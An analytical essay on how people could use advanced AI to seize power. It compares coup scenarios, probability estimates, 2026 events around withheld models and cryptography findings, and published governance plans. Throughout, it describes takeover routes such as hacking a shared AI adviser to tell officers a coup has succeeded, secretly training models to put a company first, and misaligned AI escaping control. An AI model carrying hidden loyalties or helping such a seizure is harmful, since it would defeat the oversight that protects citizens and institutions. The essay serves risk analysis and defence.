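Someone with exclusive access to the strongest AI could probably use its advice sooner than its other capabilities. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency and gets sole use of a huge AI workforce that excels at political strategy, persuasion and law. The ruling party wins landslides with finely targeted messages, while the AI monitors the population and picks out opponents to prosecute. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually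 dissolves the legislature. Much of this is ordinary democratic backsliding, carried out with more capable help. The scenario assumes that superhuman persuasion can reliably win elections and that the opposition has no comparable AI.

Hacking could also be a quick way to seize power if the military relies on autonomous weapons, because someone with much better cyber abilities than everyone else might disable some and take over others. The attacker would have to compromise many weapons at once, but AI from a single leading project might have designed most of them and reused the same software, so one flaw could expose many systems. In Forethought's scenario, a president uses such an attack to impose martial law after the legislature resists him.

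An attacker could even work through human soldiers. In another scenario, most military personnel use the same AI adviser for strategy. A few officers with clearance for the strongest cyber tools hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. The message is meant to change what officers expect other officers to do, which Singh thinks decides coups. It may work less well than a radio broadcast, though, because officers who get private advice have to guess what their colleagues have been told.

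Weapons take longer because they have to be built. Forethought argues that AI from one project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and without human staff who might report it. But a three-month lead leaves little time to build factories in secret. In Forethought's scenario, the company already has factories. It has automated its own staff's work and then much of the economy, raised trillions of dollars and filled its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones that neutralise key officials.

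The company in that story is powerful well before it makes any drones. Stix and colleagues expect a company with a largely AI workforce to be able to outcompete human firms in almost any sector it enters. Regulators may be too slow to respond, and unions have little leverage over an employer that needs few people. They also describe how a company could gain power without planning to, as a government comes to depend on its AI for the most important strategic work and whoever controls the AI gains influence over strategic decisions. This would take years rather than months, so rivals would have more time to catch up.

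### Whether a company could overpower a state

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a company with a large enough lead could escape the control of its own government. Cotra starts by noting that defenders often need the same technology as attackers, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. People will need AI to patch software as fast as AI finds flaws in it, detect AI-run fraud and stop AI-guided drones. Cotra expects every military eventually to depend on AI for protection from other militaries' AI.

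This is dangerous but manageable while several companies have equally good AI, because a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's. Cotra accepts that the top companies are only months apart now. But once AI greatly accelerates research, the same few months become a much larger gap in ability, as in the example of A and B. Cotra sees a good chance that the leader would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Ordinary institutions and rival AI could not defend against it, so if Anthropic were the leader, people might have to rely on Claude for protection against Claude.

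The leading company would then have two ways to dominate the state. It could sell the police and the military AI that it had secretly trained to put the company first. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra thinks the second is plausible if progress is fast enough.

Defenders seem to need equally strong AI against some threats but not others. A government doesn't need the world's best AI to guard a power station or arrest an executive. Defenders may need strong AI to find cryptography that an attacker's AI can't break, but once everyone has switched to it, they no longer need AI of their own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

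Keeping several companies equally advanced would prevent the problem, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and in training models to obey the law rather than the company.

### What the companies kept back in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, is the best-documented case of a company withholding its strongest model. It is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, but gave access through *Project Glasswing* to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more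 than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in their code.

Helping others fix their security holes would be an unlikely way to begin a power grab, but Anthropic still decided who could use the model to defend themselves. Although it discussed the expansion with the US government and existing partners, it set the entry requirements itself, and no law determined which hospitals, banks or foreign governments should get access first.

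Anthropic later began selling most of Mythos's abilities to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, mainly cybersecurity and biology, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and at first limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

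The public can therefore buy nearly all the abilities of the models that companies announce. The larger gap is between those models and the ones companies haven't released. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether some internal models could ever be released safely. If the companies share that doubt, they could keep their strongest AI internal indefinitely for reasons unrelated to seeking power.

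A dispute over encryption showed that such a gap can stay hidden. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its communications, was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work.

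The administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not mention a pause in a joint statement on 5 December. They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

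The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. But many organisations have yet to adopt those standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Until the older standards are replaced, anyone who could turn the findings into a working attack might be able to read messages that opponents believed were private. This is close to what Stix and colleagues warned about, since only a few people knew of a strategically important ability. An important difference is that the companies reported it to the government, which a chief executive who meant to use it would not do.

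For several months, access to these findings depended on decisions by the companies and requests from the security agencies. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He approves of this arrangement, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". The reviews make it harder for a company to hide what its models can do, but they also give the executive branch knowledge of the most dangerous abilities, and a head of state is one of the people Forethought worries about.

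### What could stop a leader from pulling away

The leading companies have so far stayed close in capability. On the benchmarks that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a software engineering test, 69.9% to 65.5%, but lost to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on business tasks, 51.4% to 53.9%. Public models are weak evidence about internal ones, so the cryptography findings are more informative. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, using models they had not released, which would be unlikely if one of them already had a large secret lead.

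This is good evidence about the present, but weaker evidence about what happens after companies automate their research. Companies A and B are also only three months apart when A's research starts to accelerate. Evidence that research soon stops accelerating, or that the lag between the companies shrinks as progress speeds up, would count against Cotra's argument.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, make it hard to monopolise any particular ability. The best of them, mostly from Chinese companies, are some months behind the leaders. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Such models would end the kind of exclusive access that Glasswing partners had, but the leader would still be ahead because it would have a newer model by then. It would probably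 also have far more chips. Forethought's scenarios depend on millions of AI workers, and an opponent with an equally good model but a hundredth of the computing power could run only a hundredth as many.

Governments could also cut off a company's customers, staff, chips or electricity. Data centres are large, can't be moved and need a great deal of power, so a government could stop one without using AI. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act against a company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, officials ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

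The government restored access in stages, first letting a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), it lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

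That is a serious obstacle to the company takeovers that Cotra and Forethought describe, as long as the government acts early. The government might not know there is anything to stop if the company kept its internal progress secret. It also has to be able to do without the company. If the army's defences already ran on the company's AI, switching it off would leave the country exposed. In Forethought's drone scenario, the government's attempt to break up the company sets off the coup.

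The same power does not protect against a head of government, who controls it. A president planning a self-coup could use it to cut opponents, courts and the press off from the strongest AI while the executive branch kept its own access. European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch". Anthropic objected that the June letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases only through a transparent process set out in law.

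## How likely a power grab is

A head of government can cut an AI company off from its customers within hours, and no company leader has a comparable power over a head of government. Published estimates of how likely a power grab is reflect this difference. In a post on 26 November 2026, the pseudonymous author nonplus estimated about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought carried the post in its newsletter, but the estimates are one person's. nonplus assumed that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

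### The routes behind the 23%

Routes involving a head of government account for between 12 and 15 of the 23 percentage points, since routes in which a company leader acts without one add up to about 8. In nonplus's view, the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

When an autocracy overtakes the democracies, a rival state has won the race. This doesn't require anyone to seize power at home, because the autocracy's ruler may have escaped every domestic check years earlier. An estimate of 23% is therefore too high for domestic power grabs, but the domestic part is still more than 8%, because it also includes the alliance between a head of government and a company.

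The figure also covers any outcome in which a very small group controls the future, whether or not the group took control illegitimately. It would include the 80,000 Hours scenario in which executives end up steering the world, even if they never broke a law, but not a case where a general used AI to take over a middling country while the great powers stayed democratic.

The estimate for company leaders is lower because they have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The AI Futures Project cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

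An alliance between a head of government and the leader of an AI company makes a power grab easier. The head of government lawfully commands the army and the police and can cut rivals off from AI. The company has the strongest AI and can change whom that AI obeys. Normally each side can obstruct the other, as Anthropic did when it refused the Department of War's terms, but an alliance removes both checks. The alliance has weaknesses, because two ambitious people have to trust each other with a secret, and each will soon be able to do without the other.

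Cotra worries more about companies, because a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI does the research. The disagreement is over whether officials would notice and act before the company could fight back. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thinks it much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise the companies, and that the executive branch will then decide which models to release and what values they have. In that case, the danger would again come from the head of government.

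The 23% combines nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more fine-grained gut estimates. Splitting a question up like this can expose inconsistent beliefs and show which answers matter most, but it doesn't add any outside data. Small differences in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If a plot has to clear four hurdles, it succeeds about 6% of the time when the chance of clearing each is 50%, and about 24% of the time when the chance is 70%. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether an army's chance of accepting obedient robots is nearer 50% or 70%, so nonplus gives wide ranges.

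### Comparing the estimates

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published Kastner's story about a quiet takeover by a company chief, shared its team's guesses at the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. The guesses ranged from 2% to 20%. The team thinks the probability is higher if takeovers by small groups are included, though it notes that many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes look more like the work of one person than of a conspiracy.

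| Source | Outcome | Assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus, all routes | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | About 23% |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies (foreign) | Same | Same | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government allies with an AI company (domestic) | Same | Same | One of the two largest routes |
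| A company leader acts without a head of government (domestic) | Same | Same | About 8% in total |
| AI Futures Project | One chief executive becomes dictator | No AI takeover | 2% to 20% |
| AI Futures Project, with groups | A chief executive or a small group seizes power | No AI takeover | Higher, no figure given |

The 8% and the 2% to 20% are estimates of different events under different assumptions, so they don't show that the two sources agree. The 8% covers groups of up to 24 people, while the team's range covers one person.

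The estimates also assume different conditions. The world could avoid AI takeover without solving alignment, perhaps because nobody builds superintelligence, and a chief executive would then have little chance of becoming dictator. Or governments might coordinate a slowdown until researchers solve alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive's takeover would be less likely in that case, because a slowdown would probably put officials inside the companies. Both differences should make the team's estimates lower than nonplus's, so a team member who says 20% is much more worried about company chiefs than nonplus is.

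These opinions also aren't independent. Kastner's scenario draws heavily on Forethought's report, and all three of the report's authors gave feedback on the scenario. Everyone involved also chose to work on this threat, so they probably rate it higher than others would.

Both sources' forecasts depend on assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and that researchers then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, would lower the 23% to about 9%. Coups with AI that only seems loyal would add to that 9%.

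### Why armies are hard to capture

Skeptics have written more about rogue AI than about human plotters. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that AI will overthrow governments by force, partly from experience as a company commander in the US military. To do so, AI would have to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or use threats or persuasion to get the armed forces to stand down. In each case, it would also have to want power and be physically able to win, and people would have to be careless enough to let it.

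The American military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, with thousands of aircraft, tanks and missiles. Most of this equipment is physically guarded, needs people to operate it and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones in service today have human pilots and narrow AI, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

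Armies also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them, especially because the delays give people time to notice the risks.

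How much of this applies to a human plotter depends on who the plotter is.

| What a takeover needs | Company leader | Head of government |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants power | An ambitious executive | An ambitious politician |
| Control of existing weapons | About as hard as for rogue AI, unless the military runs on the company's AI | Much easier, since the people who operate the weapons already take the leader's orders |
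| New weapons | Needs factories and secrecy | Can order them openly, if the legislature pays |
| Armed forces that stand down | Has to persuade or threaten commanders | Can order it, though soldiers may refuse |
| People who give AI control of weapons | Needs buyers who miss a hidden loyalty | Can push for the handover on purpose |

Whether AI will want power is an open question, but plenty of politicians have wanted to stay in office illegally. The leaders of AI companies have suspected one another of similar ambitions. According to the AI Futures Project, emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman show that fear of a dictatorship built on AI helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. In one of them, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the founders shared a colleague's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, and he warned against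 giving that colleague the same opportunity.

Steckler's evidence about guarded, offline equipment is a strong reason to doubt that a company leader acting alone could seize power, but hardly any reason to doubt that a president could. The point about slow adoption applies to both, because neither can use robots that the army doesn't have. But a president might need only a few obedient brigades, and those could be automated long before the rest of the army.

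Slow adoption is also a stronger argument for low risk over the next ten years than over the century that nonplus's figure covers. If armies took as long to replace soldiers as they took to replace horses, they would still finish in the 2050s. The delay lowers the total risk only if people use the time to put safeguards in place, or if rulers have lost the chance to seize power by then.

The argument from compounding has a similar limit. Any one route is improbable because it requires several unlikely steps, but there are many routes. Six independent routes with a 4% chance each would give a combined chance of about 22%. Steckler would have to show that the routes are much less likely than that, or that the same obstacle blocks most of them. A shared obstacle is plausible for routes that rely on armed force, but some routes don't. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar,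 who co-wrote Forethought's report, said she was thinking mainly of softer methods than robot armies, such as turning public opinion against opponents and making deals with other powerful groups. She also expects wealth to bring political power more easily than it does now.

### The record of rich democracies

Rich, long-established democracies have very rarely lost their governments to coups, which fits Singh's account of which countries are vulnerable. As an illustration, if 30 rich democracies had each gone 50 years without a successful coup, that would make 1,500 country-years without one. A rate of one coup per 1,500 country-years would give each country about a 5% chance of a coup by 2100. By the usual statistical standard, that record would also be compatible with a rate of up to about one in 500, which would give each country about a 14% chance.

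Even a successful coup would usually give the plotters control of only one country. So anyone who thinks there is more than an 8% chance of a group gaining control of humanity's future through domestic routes has to believe that AI greatly raises the odds.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. If that is why rich democracies have been stable, the past fifty years are a poor guide to a period in which machines do the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends much less on its citizens than one that taxes their wages. Hadshar made the same point about power grabs in the interview and expects plotters to stop needing willing accomplices.

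This is a good reply, but it applies only once AI has replaced those people. Until then, the record remains almost fully relevant. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved on the systems of late 2025. She expects later AI to automate most or all human work, and much of the disagreement about probabilities stems from disagreement over when, or whether, that will happen.

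A count of successful coups also leaves out failed attempts, such as South Korea's in 2024, when the elected president of a rich democracy tried to seize power by declaring martial law. Attempts like this might become more common if leaders expected the troops to obey. Backsliding has also done more harm to democracies than military coups have, and Venezuela lost its democracy that way.

### Rivals with their own AI

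A would-be ruler will face other powerful people who also have AI. Power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. Judges, legislators, state governors, generals, newspapers, competing companies and ordinary people could all use AI to work out what a leader was planning. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) expects that AI agents could let citizens check politicians' claims against the evidence and against the politicians' own past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes the opposite possibility, a state that uses AI to watch its citizens for dissent.

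Kastner's scenario depends on these rivals being weak. The AI Futures Project assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and accepts that a small group would find it harder to act against the government and civil society if several teams stayed close in capability. The leading teams are close now, which supports the sceptics.

Hadshar doubts that the balance of power will last. A billionaire today can't easily turn money into a huge workforce, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and become hard to coordinate in large numbers. She expects that money will buy more AI workers almost at once, as long as there are chips to run them. The rich would then gain far more from AI than everyone else, even if everyone had access to the same models.

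To stop a power grab, rivals also have to notice it and agree to act. Hadshar mainly worries that they won't, because events move too fast to follow or because the powerful deliberately confuse people. By then, AI could have replaced the officials and court staff who might have objected, and it may have no way to report wrongdoing.

In a democracy, the head of government is again harder to stop than a company leader, because officials, troops and companies all have legal reasons to cooperate. Rival elites seem likely to stop most company leaders, but they are a much less reliable defence against a president who moves gradually, has a party's support and can restrict other people's access to the strongest AI.

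### Human rulers and rogue AI

How much a given probability of a power grab matters depends partly on how it compares with AI takeover. Some people object to separating the two. *New 80k problem profile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes two of their objections. The first is that most takeovers will involve both humans and AI seeking power, so it will be hard to tell at the time which kind is under way. The second is that even if it becomes clear whether a human or an AI is in charge, most of the value of the future is lost either way.

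The first complaint is largely right about the early stages. A leader who uses AI to seize power can't easily have people supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the plan. The leader has to switch off monitoring and give the AI weapons, money or control of its own successors, which makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

The second complaint depends on which outcome is worse, and that is disputed. The case for fearing AI more is that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects, whereas a human ruler would probably want other people around. Kastner's story even ends in peace and prosperity. But the AI Futures Project warns that such a regime could turn to extreme brainwashing, a harsher police state or genocide. Hadshar worries about mass starvation once people can no longer earn wages, since rich countries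 already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them little. She thinks that even a comfortable welfare state under a few rulers would be much worse than a future people had a real part in choosing.

Some people argue that rule by one person could be worse than rule by AI. They think someone who seizes absolute power is likely to be unusually ruthless and may enjoy humiliating enemies, while an AI that escaped control might be merely indifferent to people or might have kept some of the decency its developers tried to give it. These are guesses about hypothetical rulers, and evidence is unlikely to settle the question soon.

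How likely and how bad each kind of takeover would be affects what people should do. Suppose that human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, that the chance of AI takeover is 20%, and that a successful coup would end the race and remove that chance. If the loss from an AI takeover is 1, the expected loss would be 0.2 without the coup and 0.1 with it, so the coup would look like an improvement.

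This conclusion assumes that a coup removes the danger from AI, which is doubtful. If *q* is the chance that the AI later discards the ruler, the expected loss from the coup is *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.2 when *q* is above about 11%. A coup in one country also leaves other countries racing, unless the new ruler has a big enough lead to stop them.

The argument also has a subtler problem. If a leader tells AI to seize power, and the AI does so and then really obeys the leader, its developers were evidently good at alignment. AI takeover was therefore probably unlikely from the start, perhaps 5% rather than 20%, and the coup replaced a future that would mostly have gone well. However, the AI's obedience is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks from outside, since a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for years to help it deal with other governments.

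Many measures reduce the risk of both human takeover and AI takeover. Audits for hidden loyalties can also find goals that nobody intended, and security against insiders makes it harder for either a chief executive or an AI to tamper with training. However, keeping several companies equally advanced makes a single dominant leader less likely but, as Cotra points out, gives each company less time to make its AI safe. Someone who thinks human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover should support such a policy only if it prevents at least ten percentage points of human takeover risk for each point of AI takeover risk it adds, while one point is enough for someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

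## What published plans say about the threat

People who disagree about the odds of a power grab can still check whether a plan guards against one. Five questions cover most of the dangers that Forethought identifies:

1. Who can give the AI orders that nobody can countermand?
2. Who can change the next model's goals, and with whose approval?
3. Who sees what the leaders ask of the AI?
4. Who outside has comparable AI?
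5. What happens if the attacker is the head of government or the project's own chief?

The first four questions test for singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Heads of government and project chiefs need a separate question because they may have the authority to switch off the other safeguards.

### The plans compared

Some plans are mainly about keeping the United States ahead of China. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are warier of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose that great powers threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to a monopoly on superintelligence, to deter one another from seeking one. The Trump administration's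 *AI Action Plan* (2025) is a programme for speeding up American AI, building data centres and selling the technology to allies.

Other plans would stop the race. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes banning superintelligence for 20 years while states build international institutions to manage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), favours building the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and then halting it.

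The companies have written plans too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks. The three leading companies each have a safety framework that describes what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

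The two newest documents date from this autumn. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people.

In the table, "open" means that the plan leaves the matter unsettled.

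| Plan | Who commands the AI | Who can change its goals | Who sees leaders' requests | Who else has comparable AI | If a leader is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | US government | The government's project | Open | Allies, on American terms | Existing constitutional checks |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each state decides | Each state decides | Rival spies, in part | Rival great powers | Rivals may sabotage a bid for world dominance |
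| *AI Action Plan* | Agencies, for the AI they buy | Developers, within federal buying rules | Open | Anyone, through open models | Open |
| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody commands superintelligence for 20 years | Regulators restrict AI that improves AI | Open | Everyone stays below the same ceiling | Other member states enforce the ban |
| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Nobody commands superintelligence during a halt | Nobody trains more dangerous models | Open | Everyone stops | The halt denies leaders the tool |
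| Google DeepMind's AGI safety paper | The developer | The developer | The developer's own monitors | Open | Outside the definition of misuse |
| Anthropic's policy | Company leaders | Company leaders, with some outside review | Planned records of development work | Open | A trust elects part of the board; open for a president |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Company leaders | Company leaders, with advice from internal safety bodies | Open | Open | OpenAI's board can overrule its managers; open for a president |
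| White House accord | Company leaders | Company leaders, with auditors checking controls | Open | Rival signatories, though nothing guarantees it | Reports go to directors; open for a president |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Each company, as now | Each company, after showing safeguards | Outside the scope of the limits | Rivals under the same limits | Outside the scope of the limits |

The right-hand column has the weakest answers. Several plans include some check on a company chief taking absolute power, even if it is only a board of directors. To stop an elected head of government from doing the same, they rely on the existing constitution, on foreign rivals or on nobody having superintelligence.

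### Plans that name the threat

Several published plans plainly describe the danger of power grabs. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses at length the threat of people using AI to seize power. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, one of which he runs. One of his fears is that a handful of people could control an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

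Amodei also argues that democracies should not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, and should be very cautious about fully autonomous weapons. Amodei is open to new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment, and says companies should publicly promise not to stockpile weapons, manipulate public opinion or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. That last promise is directly relevant to who sees the leaders' requests, but Amodei doesn't say who outside the company would check that it is kept.

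Anthropic has built a partial safeguard against power grabs into its model specification, which it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. The rule covers presidents as well as company chiefs, and it applies to requests from Anthropic itself. But Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, and the constitution covers only its mainstream public models. A company chief who can train a different model, or use one that refuses nothing, can get around the rule.

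In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mainly list what a plan should cover. They name "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as one of many "grand challenges", alongside new weapons, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. They dispute the belief that, once alignment is solved, a well-behaved superintelligence would solve the remaining problems. That belief fails for human takeover, because a superintelligence that obeys the people seizing power would not stop them.

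MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare now. They suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. They also want to make it more likely that the politicians and executives with the most power over AI are competent and accountable. Some safeguards, such as agreements to share power afterwards, are feasible only before the intelligence explosion, because whoever has just won the race has much less reason to share power than someone who might still lose. They don't work these proposals out in detail.

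Other plans mention the threat briefly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that becomes permanent, as one of four routes to catastrophe. A worldwide halt would keep superintelligence from would-be dictators, but a leader could still use AI that the halt allowed, which might already be good enough to replace many officials. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but didn't specify who would judge which uses do.

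### The government as the safe pair of hands

Aschenbrenner described this mechanism almost a year before Forethought published its report. To explain why a Chinese victory would be so bad, *Situational Awareness* describes a dictator whose robot soldiers and police are "perfectly obedient", which would end the risk of coups and popular rebellions. Aschenbrenner also warns that if private companies built superintelligence, individual chief executives might be able to "literally coup the US government". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he writes that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly have enough power to seize control" from forces that lack it.

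Aschenbrenner proposes putting superintelligence under government control, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. American courts, elections and constitutional limits have lasted more than two centuries, while AI companies have a poor record of governing themselves. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back in charge within days.

This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a company's chief executive, but it works much less well against a president, because constitutional checks have depended on people who could refuse orders. Robots that free a foreign dictator from the fear of a mutiny would do the same for an American president, unless someone had trained them to put the law first. Congress would still control the money, and courts could still rule against the president. But Aschenbrenner doesn't explain who would set the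 AI's loyalties, who would see the orders or how anyone could block them.

The plan would also make official policy of the alliance between a head of government and an AI company that worries nonplus.

In the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the check on a national leader comes from other countries, which would respond to a state that seemed about to monopolise superintelligence with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. The three also write, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI-driven surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". Their deterrent could stop a leader who wanted to rule the world, but it is a poor defence against one who wants to rule only at home, because foreign governments may not notice or care, and some might prefer the new ruler to the parliament that held power before. The threat of sabotage also gives a leader an excuse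 for secrecy and emergency powers.

Amadori and colleagues survey what they call the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor to reach superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. They doubt that a state that won the race could be sure of remaining stable internally. One of them, Andrea Miotti, also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, whose plan would avoid this problem by preventing any state from winning the race.

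### A definition that leaves out the developer

Google DeepMind's paper is careful, but the four kinds of risk it lists leave out a power grab by a company's leaders. Misuse is when a user instructs the AI to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is when the AI causes harm without realising it. A structural risk is harm that comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

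A chief executive who orders the company's AI to help overthrow the government fits none of these categories. The order doesn't go against the developer's intent, because the chief executive decides what the developer intends. The AI isn't misaligned or mistaken, since it understands the order and carries it out. And someone is at fault. A president who bought the AI and used it for a coup would count as a user, so the company's safeguards against misuse might apply, as Anthropic's contract limits did for a while. But if the president and the chief executive were working together, the coup would again fit none of the categories.

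The paper can reasonably be defended because it covers technical measures that a developer can take, and a developer cannot restrain itself by technical means alone. Some of these measures would also help against human plotters. For example, better tools for reading a model's internal workings could expose a loyalty planted in it, if someone other than the plotter can use them.

The safety frameworks also do little to address a power grab by a company's own chief executive. They concentrate on what a model might enable, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and on stopping thieves from stealing it. A chief executive already has the model, so the main safeguard is someone who can overrule them, and there the companies offer somewhat more. Under OpenAI's framework, managers decide with advice from an internal safety group, and the board can reverse their decisions.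 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects part of its board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings.

That is a real check, and the trust would be well placed to use it, but it can ask for a review only if it suspects something. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's reports still rely largely on self-reporting. A goal Anthropic announced with the third version of the policy may be more useful against a plotter. The company intends to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The trust could use this system to watch the chief executive, the most dangerous insider, if the records covered the chief executive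 and the trust received the results. If only the chief executive received them, the system would be more likely to catch whistleblowers than a plotting chief executive.

### The White House accord

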